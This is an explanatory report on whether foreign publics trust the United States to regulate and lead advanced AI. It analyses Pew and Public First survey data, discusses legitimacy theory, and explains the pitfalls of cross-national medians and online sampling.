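# International public opinion on trusting the United States to lead advanced AI

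## What would it mean for foreign publics to accept American leadership in AI?

Pollsters measure foreign opinion of American leadership in AI by asking people who is ahead, whose rules they trust and whose products they would use. One of the larger surveys, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, along with separate samples of Americans. It mostly concerns the AI that people already encounter in daily life. Whether foreign publics would accept American control of far more powerful AI is harder to answer and depends a good deal on what "accept" and "American" mean.

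### AGI under American control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but researchers and companies define the standard differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the benchmark and divide general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote OpenAI's definition as one of several that suit the people who wrote them, and think the term is too vague to identify any real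 technology.

On some definitions, AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Other researchers disagree that AGI is here. Joscha Bach, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. This disagreement makes polling difficult, because one respondent who hears "AGI" may picture a better chatbot and another a machine that outthinks every government.

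A US-controlled AGI is one run by the US government or by a company under US jurisdiction. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The definition also includes companies because the government can overrule them, and has done so.

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national" from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the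 US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). No earlier export control had targeted specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" firms, all American (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

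That episode lasted under three weeks and involved two commercial products. With an AGI the stakes could be much larger. International relations scholars call the present world "anarchic" because no authority stands above states, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligent AI could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes such a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's preferred outcome across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. It is deeply uncertain whether any AI could deliver this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect other countries' nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But even a person in Jakarta or Lyon who doesn't believe in world domination has a stake if their hospital or employer comes to depend on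 a system that officials in Washington can switch off.

Foreign publics have no vote over American officials. A democratic government answers to its own people, not to everyone whose interests its actions seriously affect. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls this a deep flaw from any broadly cosmopolitan point of view. Foreigners do have indirect influence through their markets and their own governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that has some influence over how companies deploy models but has no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where companies make them.

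### The right to rule and the belief in it

Whether American control of an AGI would be legitimate can mean whether the United States would have the right to such power, or whether people widely believe it would. Buchanan and Keohane draw this distinction for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, calling the first normative legitimacy and the second sociological legitimacy. Their essay is about normative legitimacy. Opinion polls can measure only sociological legitimacy, so everything that follows concerns legitimacy belief, meaning a person's belief that an actor has the right to exercise power. Even if 80% of Brazilians accepted American control of an AGI, that control might still be unjust.

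The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he wrote that some people obey the powerful from habit or for gain, some only pretend to be loyal, and others submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative. Weber thought that systems of authority normally also need people to believe they are legitimate, and that order resting on this belief is more stable than order resting on self-interest or habit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains.

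People's reasons for accepting American leadership matter a lot, and a yes-or-no poll question does not reveal them. A South Korean who tells a pollster that she would accept a US-controlled AGI may think the United States is entitled to run one. Or she may think that China would be worse and that her country cannot build its own, in which case her support could vanish if a third option appeared.

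Buchanan and Keohane distinguish accepting an institution's authority from agreeing with its decisions. People who accept its authority see a reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whatever they think of a particular rule. For example, a Dutch hospital director would accept American authority by complying with a decision they thought foolish because Washington was entitled to make it, but not by welcoming a decision just because it suited the hospital.

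Whether foreign publics believe American leadership is legitimate may not matter. Weber allowed for rulers so secure, and subjects so helpless, that the rulers can drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy. If an AGI gave the United States that kind of power, foreign opinion might not constrain it at all. Weber's account also faces an objection from the political theorist David Beetham. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham argues that power is legitimate when people's own standards can justify it, and that Weber left those standards out. This objection seems right and useful in practice. Hardly anyone can have a settled opinion about an arrangement that nobody has yet proposed to them in any detail, but plenty of people have views about what would entitle a country to such power, and researchers can survey those views.

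### Five attitudes that people run together

Surveys can measure at least five attitudes that bear on American leadership, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. In the table, the question on regulation paraphrases Pew's, and the other questions are invented.

| Attitude | What it is | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability | A good general opinion of a country, whatever one thinks of its AI policy | Do you have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of the United States? |
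| Perceived lead | A view of which country is ahead in AI, whether or not it is | Which country has the most advanced AI today? |
| Trust to regulate | Trust that a government will regulate the use of AI effectively | Do you trust the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively? |
| Trust in AI products | Willingness to rely on AI systems from that country | Would you let an American company's AI system handle your medical records? |
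| Acceptance of authority | Legitimacy belief about a country's power over AI | If an American company built an AGI, would the US government have the right to decide which countries could use it? |

Each of these can occur without the next. A retired teacher in Warsaw may like the United States but be sure that China has overtaken it in AI. An engineer in Munich may be certain that the Americans are ahead, but think they got there by refusing to regulate anything. A lawyer in Nairobi may expect American agencies to police AI competently, but keep client files out of American chatbots because a US court could order the company to hand them over. A doctor in São Paulo may use an American model every working day and find it excellent, but be furious at the idea that Washington could decide whether a Brazilian hospital is allowed to have it.

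The doctor's case matters most for the question of AGI. She supports American AI in the sense that she uses it, which is what sales figures and user counts measure. But her heavy use also gives her more reason to object to American control, because she would lose more if her access were cut off.

The easier measurements still have some value, because the attitudes tend to go together. Pew Research Center finds that people with a better opinion of the United States are generally more likely to trust it to regulate AI. But that is a tendency across a population, and it concerns two closely related attitudes. Liking America is much less closely related to accepting that America may decide for one's own country, so a pollster who wants to know about that acceptance has to ask about it.

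### Who is "the United States"?

A respondent who hears "the United States" may think of the president, the American government as an institution, or American companies. Pollsters usually don't specify which one they mean or find out which one the respondent had in mind.

The June 2026 order shows how much these can differ. The government cut foreigners off, and Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but said that this order did not meet that standard. A Canadian customer polled the next day might blame the president and expect the next one to behave better, conclude that no American government is a safe supplier, or think well of the company for protesting. If asked whether he trusts "the United States" on AI, he would have to combine these judgments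 into one answer, which could be yes or no depending on whether the previous question mentioned the White House or a chatbot he likes.

An opinion about a president may not outlast the president, but an AGI, and whatever rules come with it, could stay in American hands for decades. A poll that mostly records feelings about the current president is therefore weak evidence for or against long-term acceptance of American leadership. Trust in the companies does a foreign user little good if a company must switch off its service when the government orders it to. Anthropic's customers lost their service within a day or so of the letter.

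### How to read a cross-national survey

Reports on surveys in many countries usually lead with a cross-country median. This is the middle value when the national results are listed in order, so each country counts once whatever its population. Pew's figure of 37% for trust in the United States to regulate AI is such a median.

The median level of trust across countries describes a typical country, but describing a typical person also requires the countries' populations. For example, if 20%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 80% of people in five invented countries trust the United States, the median is 40%. If the country at 80% has a billion inhabitants and the others have 50 million each, about 73% of all the people in the five countries trust the United States.

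Net trust is the share of people who trust an actor minus the share who distrust it. If 45% trust the United States and 40% distrust it, net trust is plus 5 points. The figure is useful for comparisons, but it doesn't show how many people have no opinion. Net trust is zero both in a country that splits 48% to 48% and in one where 10% trust, 10% distrust and 80% have no opinion, although the political situations in the two countries are very different.

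Subtracting median distrust from median trust can also give a misleading figure for net trust. In the invented results below, median trust is 40% and median distrust is 45%, a difference of minus 5 points, but the median of the three countries' net trust is plus 5.

| Country | Trust | Distrust | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | −30 |
| B | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| C | 50% | 45% | +5 |

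Country B has the median trust figure and country C has the median distrust figure, so subtracting one from the other mixes two different publics. Calculating net trust in each country first and then taking the median gives a typical net figure.

Poll results also depend on who answered. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster picks telephone numbers or addresses at random. With 1,000 respondents, the result will then usually be within about 3 percentage points of the truth if chance is the only source of error. The margin is somewhat wider once the pollster weights the answers to match the population. Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone in 13 of the countries it surveyed and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria.

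Many cheaper surveys use panels of online volunteers instead. Suppose that 60% of a country's people are online and half of them trust the United States, while only 30% of those offline do. The true national figure is 42%, but a volunteer panel can only reach people who are online, so it will give a figure near 50% whether it has 1,000 respondents or 100,000. Weighting by age and education helps to the extent that these explain the gap between the two groups. It cannot correct for traits that the pollster never measured, such as comfort with technology, which matters in a survey about AI because people who sign up for online panels may be unusually comfortable with it.

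A poll can be reliable even if people answer it online. Pew's American panel answers mostly or partly online, but Pew recruits its members through random samples of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult in the country a chance of selection. Readers can learn more about a new poll from how the pollster found the respondents than from how many there were.

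## Do people in other countries trust the United States to regulate AI?

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center found that more people distrusted than trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 15 of the 24 other countries it surveyed, including 12 where a majority were distrustful. But trust outweighed distrust in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, three of the most populous countries, so whether "the world" distrusts American regulation depends on whether one counts countries or people. When Pew asked again in 2026, China was more trusted than the United States, though largely or entirely in countries where Pew had not asked the question the year before.

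### What Pew asked

Interviewers described AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked people how much they had heard about it. They also asked how much trust people had in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". For each, people could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". Pew Research Center counted "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and "none at all" as distrust.

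Combined figures for trust and distrust don't show how strongly people feel. In South Korea, 58% trust the United States to regulate AI, but only 13% trust it a lot, compared with 47% in Nigeria. In France, 39% of adults don't trust the US at all, as do 42% in Turkey.

The wording also doesn't specify what the United States would regulate. A German respondent might think of American agencies regulating OpenAI, or of the US government setting rules for AI that Germans use at home. She could easily trust the US to do the first but resent it doing the second. "Effectively" refers to competence, so a "yes" doesn't mean she thinks the US has any right to decide for Germany. An example about recognising speech and pictures also wouldn't lead respondents to think of AGI.

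### Which countries trust the United States

Across all 25 countries, the United States came third of the four.

| Who would regulate AI | Median trust | Median distrust | Median not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

These medians include Americans, 44% of whom trust their own country to regulate AI and 47% of whom don't. Without them, the result is slightly worse for the United States, with a median of 36% trusting it and 50% distrusting it across the 24 foreign countries.

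Trust ranges from 79% in Nigeria to 21% in France. The "not sure" column excludes the few people who refused to answer.

| Country | Trust the US | Distrust | Not sure | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 11% | 8% | +68 |
| Israel | 70% | 22% | 7% | +48 |
| India | 64% | 17% | 11% | +47 |
| Kenya | 62% | 18% | 19% | +44 |
| South Korea | 58% | 26% | 16% | +32 |
| Hungary | 56% | 32% | 11% | +24 |
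| Indonesia | 54% | 33% | 12% | +21 |
| South Africa | 50% | 35% | 15% | +15 |
| Japan | 41% | 32% | 27% | +9 |
| Greece | 37% | 58% | 4% | −21 |
| Poland | 37% | 52% | 11% | −15 |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 48% | 14% | −11 |
| Argentina | 35% | 41% | 24% | −6 |
| Brazil | 35% | 45% | 18% | −10 |
| Netherlands | 35% | 56% | 9% | −21 |
| Spain | 34% | 56% | 10% | −22 |
| Canada | 33% | 56% | 10% | −23 |
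| Germany | 33% | 56% | 11% | −23 |
| Italy | 32% | 52% | 15% | −20 |
| Australia | 30% | 67% | 3% | −37 |
| Sweden | 25% | 58% | 16% | −33 |
| Mexico | 24% | 60% | 14% | −36 |
| Turkey | 23% | 66% | 9% | −43 |
| France | 21% | 71% | 7% | −50 |

Europe is the most consistently distrustful region. Hungary is the only one of the ten European countries surveyed where more people trust the United States to regulate AI than distrust it (Pew counts Turkey as part of the Middle East). In Canada and Mexico, which border the United States, people also distrust American regulation by wide margins. Trust varies widely among countries that have defence treaties with the United States, from 23% to 58% across South Korea, Japan, Australia and Turkey.

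Some of the countries that most trust the United States to regulate AI are also those where people know least about it. Only 48% of Kenyans had heard or read even a little about AI, but 62% trusted the US to regulate it. So at least 14% of Kenyan adults trusted the US to regulate something they had apparently never heard of. The same subtraction gives at least 18% in both India and Nigeria. These people were presumably answering from their general impression of America. This doesn't explain all high trust, though, because four in five Israelis had heard of AI and 70% of Israelis trusted the US to regulate it.

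### Compared with whom?

A person who distrusts American regulation may distrust the alternatives more. The United States beat China in 17 of the 24 foreign countries. In Nigeria the two tied at 79%, and in Kenya the US led by a single point. China led by one point in Italy and by more in five other countries:

| Country | Trust China | Trust the US |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 64% | 54% |
| South Africa | 57% | 50% |
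| Argentina | 39% | 35% |
| Mexico | 38% | 24% |
| Turkey | 32% | 23% |

Gaps of two or three points in a single country could easily be chance. The gaps in Mexico and Indonesia are too large for that. But most people in Mexico and Turkey trust neither the United States nor China, so China's lead there reflects deep distrust of the United States as much as any confidence in China.

More people trusted the European Union than the United States in 15 of the 24 countries, and the two tied in Hungary. The United States did better in the other eight: Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, India, Israel, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil. The overall medians somewhat favor the EU because nine of the 25 countries are members. A fairer comparison excludes EU members and the United States. In the remaining 15 countries, the medians are 53% for the EU, 41% for the US and 32% for China, which reduces the EU's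 lead over the US from 16 points to 12.

Most publics trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust the United States, the European Union or China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* puts trust in one's own government between 22% in Greece and 89% in India. People trusted the United States more than their own government in only five countries: Nigeria (79% for the US against 46%), Kenya (62% against 54%), Greece (37% against 22%) and, by margins too small to mean much, South Korea and Argentina. The Greek result probably reflects distrust of the Greek government more than confidence in the United States.

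People's greater trust in their own governments matters for a US-controlled AGI. Indians are among the strongest supporters of American regulation, but they trust their own government even more, with 71% trusting it a lot. An Indian who approves of American rules today could still object if those rules overrode India's.

### Who trusts the United States within each country

Trust differs widely among groups within countries, which national figures don't show. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* breaks down the answers by several of the respondents' characteristics.

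| Group with more trust in the US | Where the pattern appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People with a favourable view of the US | All 24 foreign countries | Turkey: 57%, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view |
| People more excited than concerned about AI | 19 countries | Brazil: 58%, against 30% of those more concerned |
| People on the ideological right | 15 countries, including the US | Australia: 53%, against 15% on the left |
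| Adults aged 18 to 34 | 10 countries | Nigeria: 82%, against 65% of those aged 50 and over |

Trust in the United States to regulate AI varies most consistently with people's general opinion of the country. This is also the least surprising pattern, since people who dislike a country have little reason to trust its regulators.

In many countries, people on the right are more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. The figures are 47% and 21% in Canada, and 45% and 21% in Spain. Eight of the ten European countries show a gap in this direction. Outside the United States, Australia and Israel are the only countries with this gap where more than half of people on the right trust the US. In France, 27% of people on the right do. Turkey reverses the pattern, with 30% trust on the left and 16% on the right. Pew did not ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or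 Kenya, so its survey can't show whether opinion divides along political lines in these three countries, which are among those that trust American regulation most.

Europeans who support right-wing populist parties also tend to trust the United States to regulate AI more than other Europeans do. Pew Research Center reports this gap for supporters of parties including Alternative for Germany (AfD), National Rally in France, Reform UK and Vox in Spain. Supporters of most of these parties trust the EU less than others do. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of AfD trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Some Europeans' answers about AI regulation may therefore partly reflect their general view of the EU.

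Americans divide on party lines too. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more likely to trust their own country to do so. If Americans' trust in US regulation depends partly on who is president, foreigners' trust probably does too.

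Age is less strongly related to trust in the United States than to trust in China. In 19 countries, younger adults trust China more than older adults do. In Spain, 54% of people under 35 trust China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Some of the gap comes from older people saying they are not sure, which lowers their trust without raising their distrust. Still, young Europeans who are open to American regulation may be just as open to Chinese regulation.

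### Why these patterns do not show what causes trust

In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. These figures do not show whether liking the United States causes people to trust it on AI. The national figure is 23%, which implies that about a quarter of Turks have a favourable view, ignoring people with no opinion. If diplomacy doubled that share to about half, and favourable views do cause trust, then trust in American AI regulation should rise to about 34%. If something else causes both attitudes, trust might not rise at all.

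Political views could plausibly affect both people's opinion of the United States and their trust in it to regulate AI. A right-wing Australian, for example, may have a good opinion of the country and trust its regulators because she likes the Trump administration's politics. Changing her opinion of the country through, say, a student exchange might then do little to change her views on AI. Views on AI regulation could also affect opinions of the United States. A Turkish shopkeeper, for example, might come to dislike the country because he thinks it lets its technology companies do as they please.

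In Turkey, people on the right trust American regulation less, so being right-wing cannot by itself make people trust it. More likely, "right-wing" means different things in different countries, including different attitudes toward America.

People who are excited about AI are more likely to trust the United States to regulate it, but this may have little to do with the United States, because they are also more likely to trust China, the EU and their own governments. In Mexico, 56% of those who are mainly excited trust China on AI, compared with 32% of those who are mainly concerned. In Greece, the figures for the EU are 62% and 30%. Enthusiasts may see less danger in AI and so expect any regulator to cope, or some people may be more willing than others to tell an interviewer that they trust things.

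These groups also overlap. A Vox voter in Madrid is likely to be on the right and may well like the United States, so he counts towards three of the patterns. Because the three correlations come largely from the same people, they are not three independent reasons for trust. A statistical model that included all the characteristics could partly separate them, but it would still miss causes that Pew did not measure. A survey experiment could do better, for example by giving a random half of respondents a fact about American regulation before asking the question.

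### The 2026 survey

Pew returned to the subject a year later in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers 37 countries and has a chapter on whether people trust China, the US or the EU to regulate AI. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the US and 34% the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). More people trusted China than the US or the EU in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

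The finding is important because those five places have nearly half a billion inhabitants. But it is limited, because even China, which ranked first, falls short of a majority in the median country.

Pew's 2025 and 2026 results don't show a trend in trust, because Pew did not ask the question in the same countries both years. The figure for China was 27% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, while the figure for the EU was 53% and then 34%. But none of the five places where China led was in the 2025 survey. If all five are among the seven countries behind the 2026 medians, as their incomes suggest, then at most two of the seven could have answered the question before.

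The full list is less certain. Pew put the question to 12 "countries and regions", according to CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. The list of places in Pew Research Center (2026), which describes the same spring's fieldwork, contains exactly 12 that were absent in 2025:

- Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand in Asia
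- Chile, Colombia and Peru in Latin America
- Ghana
- the West Bank and East Jerusalem

Pew may have asked about trust only in the 12 places it had missed the year before, in which case the two surveys would have no foreign country in common on this question. But ten of those 12 places are middle-income, and the reported medians cover only seven middle-income places. Either the match is a coincidence or the seven are only some of the middle-income places where Pew asked. Neither possibility would make the comparison with 2025 valid.

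Pew's 2025 data show how much the choice of countries can affect the results. Nine of the 25 countries in that survey were middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The middle column below gives the medians for those nine alone.

| Trust to regulate AI | 2025, all 25 countries | 2025, nine middle-income countries | 2026, seven middle-income countries |
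|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 39% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 50% | 35% |
| European Union | 53% | 42% | 34% |

China's figure is 12 points higher in the second column than in the first, and the EU's is 11 points lower, although nobody changed their mind. These differences account for most of China's apparent gain and more than half of the EU's apparent loss. The United States does better in the second column than in the first, but its apparent 15-point loss among middle-income countries by 2026 is not a valid comparison either, because the mix of countries changed. Nigeria and India raise the 2025 figure, and Pakistan and the West Bank are poor substitutes for them.

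Some of the countries in the 2025 survey give a result close to the 2026 one. In Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, the 2025 medians were 39% for China, 36% for the EU and 35% for the United States. These five were selected to produce that result, but they show that China already led in some sets of countries in 2025.

Opinion itself may also have changed. According to The News International, Pew senior researcher Moira Fagan pointed out that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. That could well carry over to trust in Chinese regulation. Checking this would require asking the same question in the same countries in both years. Without that comparison, the 2026 figures are best read as a first measurement in newly surveyed countries.

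Pew's interviews outside the United States ended on 13 May 2026, a month before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Neither survey can therefore show how people abroad reacted to that order.

### Does "the world" distrust American regulation?

News reports often describe Pew's country medians as shares of people. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that "48% of people" had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, but 48% is the figure for the middle country on the list, the United Kingdom. The share of people across all the countries surveyed could support the opposite conclusion.

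The table covers eight countries from the 2025 survey, with populations rounded to the nearest ten million. The last column shows each population multiplied by the share that trusts the United States.

| Country | Population (millions) | Trust the US | People who trust the US (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 64% | 934 |
| Indonesia | 290 | 54% | 157 |
| Nigeria | 240 | 79% | 190 |
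| Brazil | 210 | 35% | 74 |
| Mexico | 130 | 24% | 31 |
| Germany | 80 | 33% | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 37% | 26 |
| France | 70 | 21% | 15 |
| Total | 2,550 | | about 1,452 |

The median is 36%, halfway between the two middle results of 37% and 35%. The median for all 24 foreign countries is also 36%. The population-weighted average is 57%, or 1,452 million people who trust the United States out of 2,550 million.

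The gap is even more striking for distrust. Median distrust in these eight countries is between 46% and 47%, but the population-weighted figure is only 26%. In the typical country, more people distrust American regulation than trust it, but across the combined population, those who trust it outnumber those who distrust it by more than two to one.

The weighted average depends heavily on India, which has 57% of the people in the table. An error of 3 points in the Indian result alone would move the average by nearly 2 points, and without India the average drops to 48%. India is one of the countries where many people had never heard of AI, so a good part of its weight reflects opinions based on little knowledge. The calculation also applies the opinions of adults to whole populations, although excluding children would change the result by only about a point.

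Neither number describes world opinion, because Pew surveyed only 25 countries, and China, with about 1.4 billion people, was not one of them. If only 10% of Chinese people trusted the United States to regulate AI, adding China to the table would cut the weighted average from 57% to 40%. If half did, the average would be 54%. The median would hardly change, because China would be only one of nine countries in the table.

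Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A diplomat who wants governments to sign an agreement on American terms has to win over countries one at a time, so the median is a reasonable first guide to how many publics would object. Someone who thinks American power over AI needs the consent of the people it affects should care more about the number of people who trust the United States. But an average is a crude measure of consent, because the 934 million Indians who trust the United States cannot consent on behalf of the French.

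## Do people trust American AI more than Chinese AI?

When pollsters ask about AI models instead of governments, people generally express more trust in American AI than in Chinese AI. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. Overall, respondents trusted American models more than Chinese ones, even though in 11 of the countries more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. Most of those who distrusted American models used them anyway.

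### Which country people think is ahead

Public First polled eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the UK and the US) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), according to GZERO Media (2026). It did not poll China. The sample averaged about 1,200 people per country. News reports paraphrase the main question as who is ahead on "AI capability and innovation", which could cover anything from chatbots to factory robots.

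Public First often polls online. In January 2026, it surveyed 2,004 British adults over the internet and weighted their answers by age, gender, region and social grade, as described in *New polling for Tools for Humanity*. If it used the same method in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, its results there leave out everyone who isn't online.

The interviews almost certainly took place before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June, because *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported the results only three days later. More people named the United States than China only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the US itself. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) gives fuller figures for five of the 15 countries. The last column below is 100% minus the first two.

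| Country | China is ahead | The US is ahead | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| France | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| United States | 24% | 51% | 25% |

News outlets described these results differently. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported that "a clear majority" named China in all 11 countries. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, wrote that at least 40% did so in Canada, the UK and France. Chen is right, and "majority" is wrong for at least four of the countries. China came first in Canada, France, Mexico and the UK, but less than half the public named it in any of them.

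The Next Web's claim holds among people who picked one of the two countries. China's share of that group was 58% in Mexico, 60% in Canada and France, and 63% in the UK. These figures leave out the third of Canadians who picked neither country, perhaps because they didn't know which was ahead or didn't care.

Germans were the least convinced of American leadership, with only 23% putting the United States ahead. These figures measure public perception, not the technology itself. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by The Next Web, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on hard benchmarks has shrunk to a few percentage points. The Next Web suggests that the public noticed headlines about cheap, capable Chinese models, which is plausible, though the poll doesn't test it.

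### Two polls of Americans that disagree

Americans gave a very different answer in the same month in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. It asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 which country was more advanced in developing AI.

| Americans' answer | Public First | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| The US is ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China is ahead | 24% | 36% |
| The two are about equal | – | 18% |
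| Don't know or not sure | 25% | 33% |

The United States leads by 27 points in one poll and trails by 24 in the other, although both polls sampled the same public. The 51-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Pew let people say that the two countries were equal. Public First apparently did not, since its American answers add up to 100% without that option. This can't explain why China's share was 12 points lower in the Public First poll. Without an "equal" option, people who would have chosen it have to give another answer, which could only raise China's share or leave it unchanged.

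Differences between the samples probably don't explain it either. People who use AI chatbots are more likely than others to put the United States ahead, and an online poll may well include too many of them. But only 16% of chatbot users told Pew that the US was more advanced. The figure was 18% among men and 17% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, so no mix of these groups would come close to 51%.

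The wording is a more likely cause. Dahlkamp describes Public First's respondents as judging which country is the "dominant AI superpower", although that phrase may be a journalist's rather than the pollster's. An American could easily think both that the US dominates AI because it has the richest companies and that China's technology is more advanced. The earlier questions in each survey may also have affected the answers.

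Public First's foreign results are less secure than the headlines suggested, because different wording seems able to move answers by much more than China's 13-point lead in Canada and France. Different wording could also widen that lead. If Pew's question affected Canadians as it apparently did Americans, China's lead in Canada would be far larger. Public First's poll is decent evidence that many people in allied countries no longer take American leadership for granted, but its exact margins deserve little weight.

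Two days before the government's order to Anthropic, President Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Few of his supporters seem to agree. In a Pew Research Center survey, 30% of Republicans said China was more advanced in AI, and 17% said the US was. Among all Americans, 43% think it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. That share is 56% among those aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. About half of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expect AI to narrow it.

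### Whose models people trust

Public First also asked people whose AI models they trusted, and they put their own country's first. Among foreign models, Japan's had the highest net trust at plus 22 points, America's came second at plus 16, and China's came tenth at minus 8, as Chen reports.

The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so its score does not mean that most people were lukewarm about its models.

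People were less hostile to American models than to Chinese ones, but perhaps not very enthusiastic about them. Outside the United States, 19% of respondents said they did not trust an American model. If the net trust score of plus 16 covers the same people, about 35% trusted American models and nearly half had no firm view.

The poll left out China, whose public is the most likely to trust Chinese models, but this can't account for the American lead. Suppose Public First had included China, counted every country equally, and found net trust there of plus 80 for Chinese models and minus 40 for American ones. Overall net trust would rise from minus 8 to about minus 3 for Chinese models and fall from plus 16 to about plus 13 for American ones, which would still lead by about 16 points.

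Japan's first place is odd, because few people abroad can have used a Japanese chatbot. Even the Japanese are turning to American ones. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a study by the polling company Morning Consult, finds that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gained more users in Japan than any other brand it tracked there in the year to April 2026, each rising by over 15 percentage points. People abroad who said they trusted Japanese models were presumably thinking of Japan, perhaps of its cars and electronics, rather than any model.

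*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) found that China now has a better image than the United States in most of the countries Pew surveyed. If people judged AI models by their country's image, Chinese models should have done better. The two polls cover different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something besides general goodwill helps American models or hurts Chinese ones. Familiarity with ChatGPT could be part of it, as could fear of what the Chinese state might do with personal data.

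### Trust in ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing", without mentioning where the brand comes from. In surveys through April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT was positive in all 28 countries for which Laughlin gives a figure. It ranged from plus 3 in Canada and plus 7 in Australia to plus 73 in India and plus 80 in Nigeria. It averaged plus 20 in Europe, plus 50 in Asia, and above plus 50 in Africa and South America.

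A positive score is only weak evidence of trust, because people tend to give brands the benefit of the doubt. In the United States, AI is among the ten most distrusted of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, yet the leading AI brands there average about plus 9. The differences between countries are more informative. Canadians and Australians trust ChatGPT much less than Brazilians and Indonesians do, and in Australia, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, more people aged 65 and over distrust it than trust it.

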